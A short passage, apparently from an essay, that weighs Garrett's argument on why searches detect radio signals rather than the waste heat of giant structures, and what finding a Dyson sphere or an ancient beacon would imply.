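The model also fits radio signals much better than it fits waste heat. Garrett recommends searching for the heat of giant structures, which, according to *SETI's blind spot*, stays detectable whatever technology produces it. A civilisation whose energy use kept growing with its technology would become easier to see. Garrett's account can explain why we see no waste heat only if technology keeps improving while energy use levels off, but the argument about older civilisations assumes that energy use keeps growing.

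Finding a Dyson sphere still in use after millions of years would count against Garrett's argument, because it would show that an advanced civilisation can stay visible. An ancient radio beacon would be consistent with the argument, because Garrett allows for automatic transmitters that keep running after their makers lose interest in radio. Garrett also expects searches to find slow-growing civilisations first, since they stay detectable longest.
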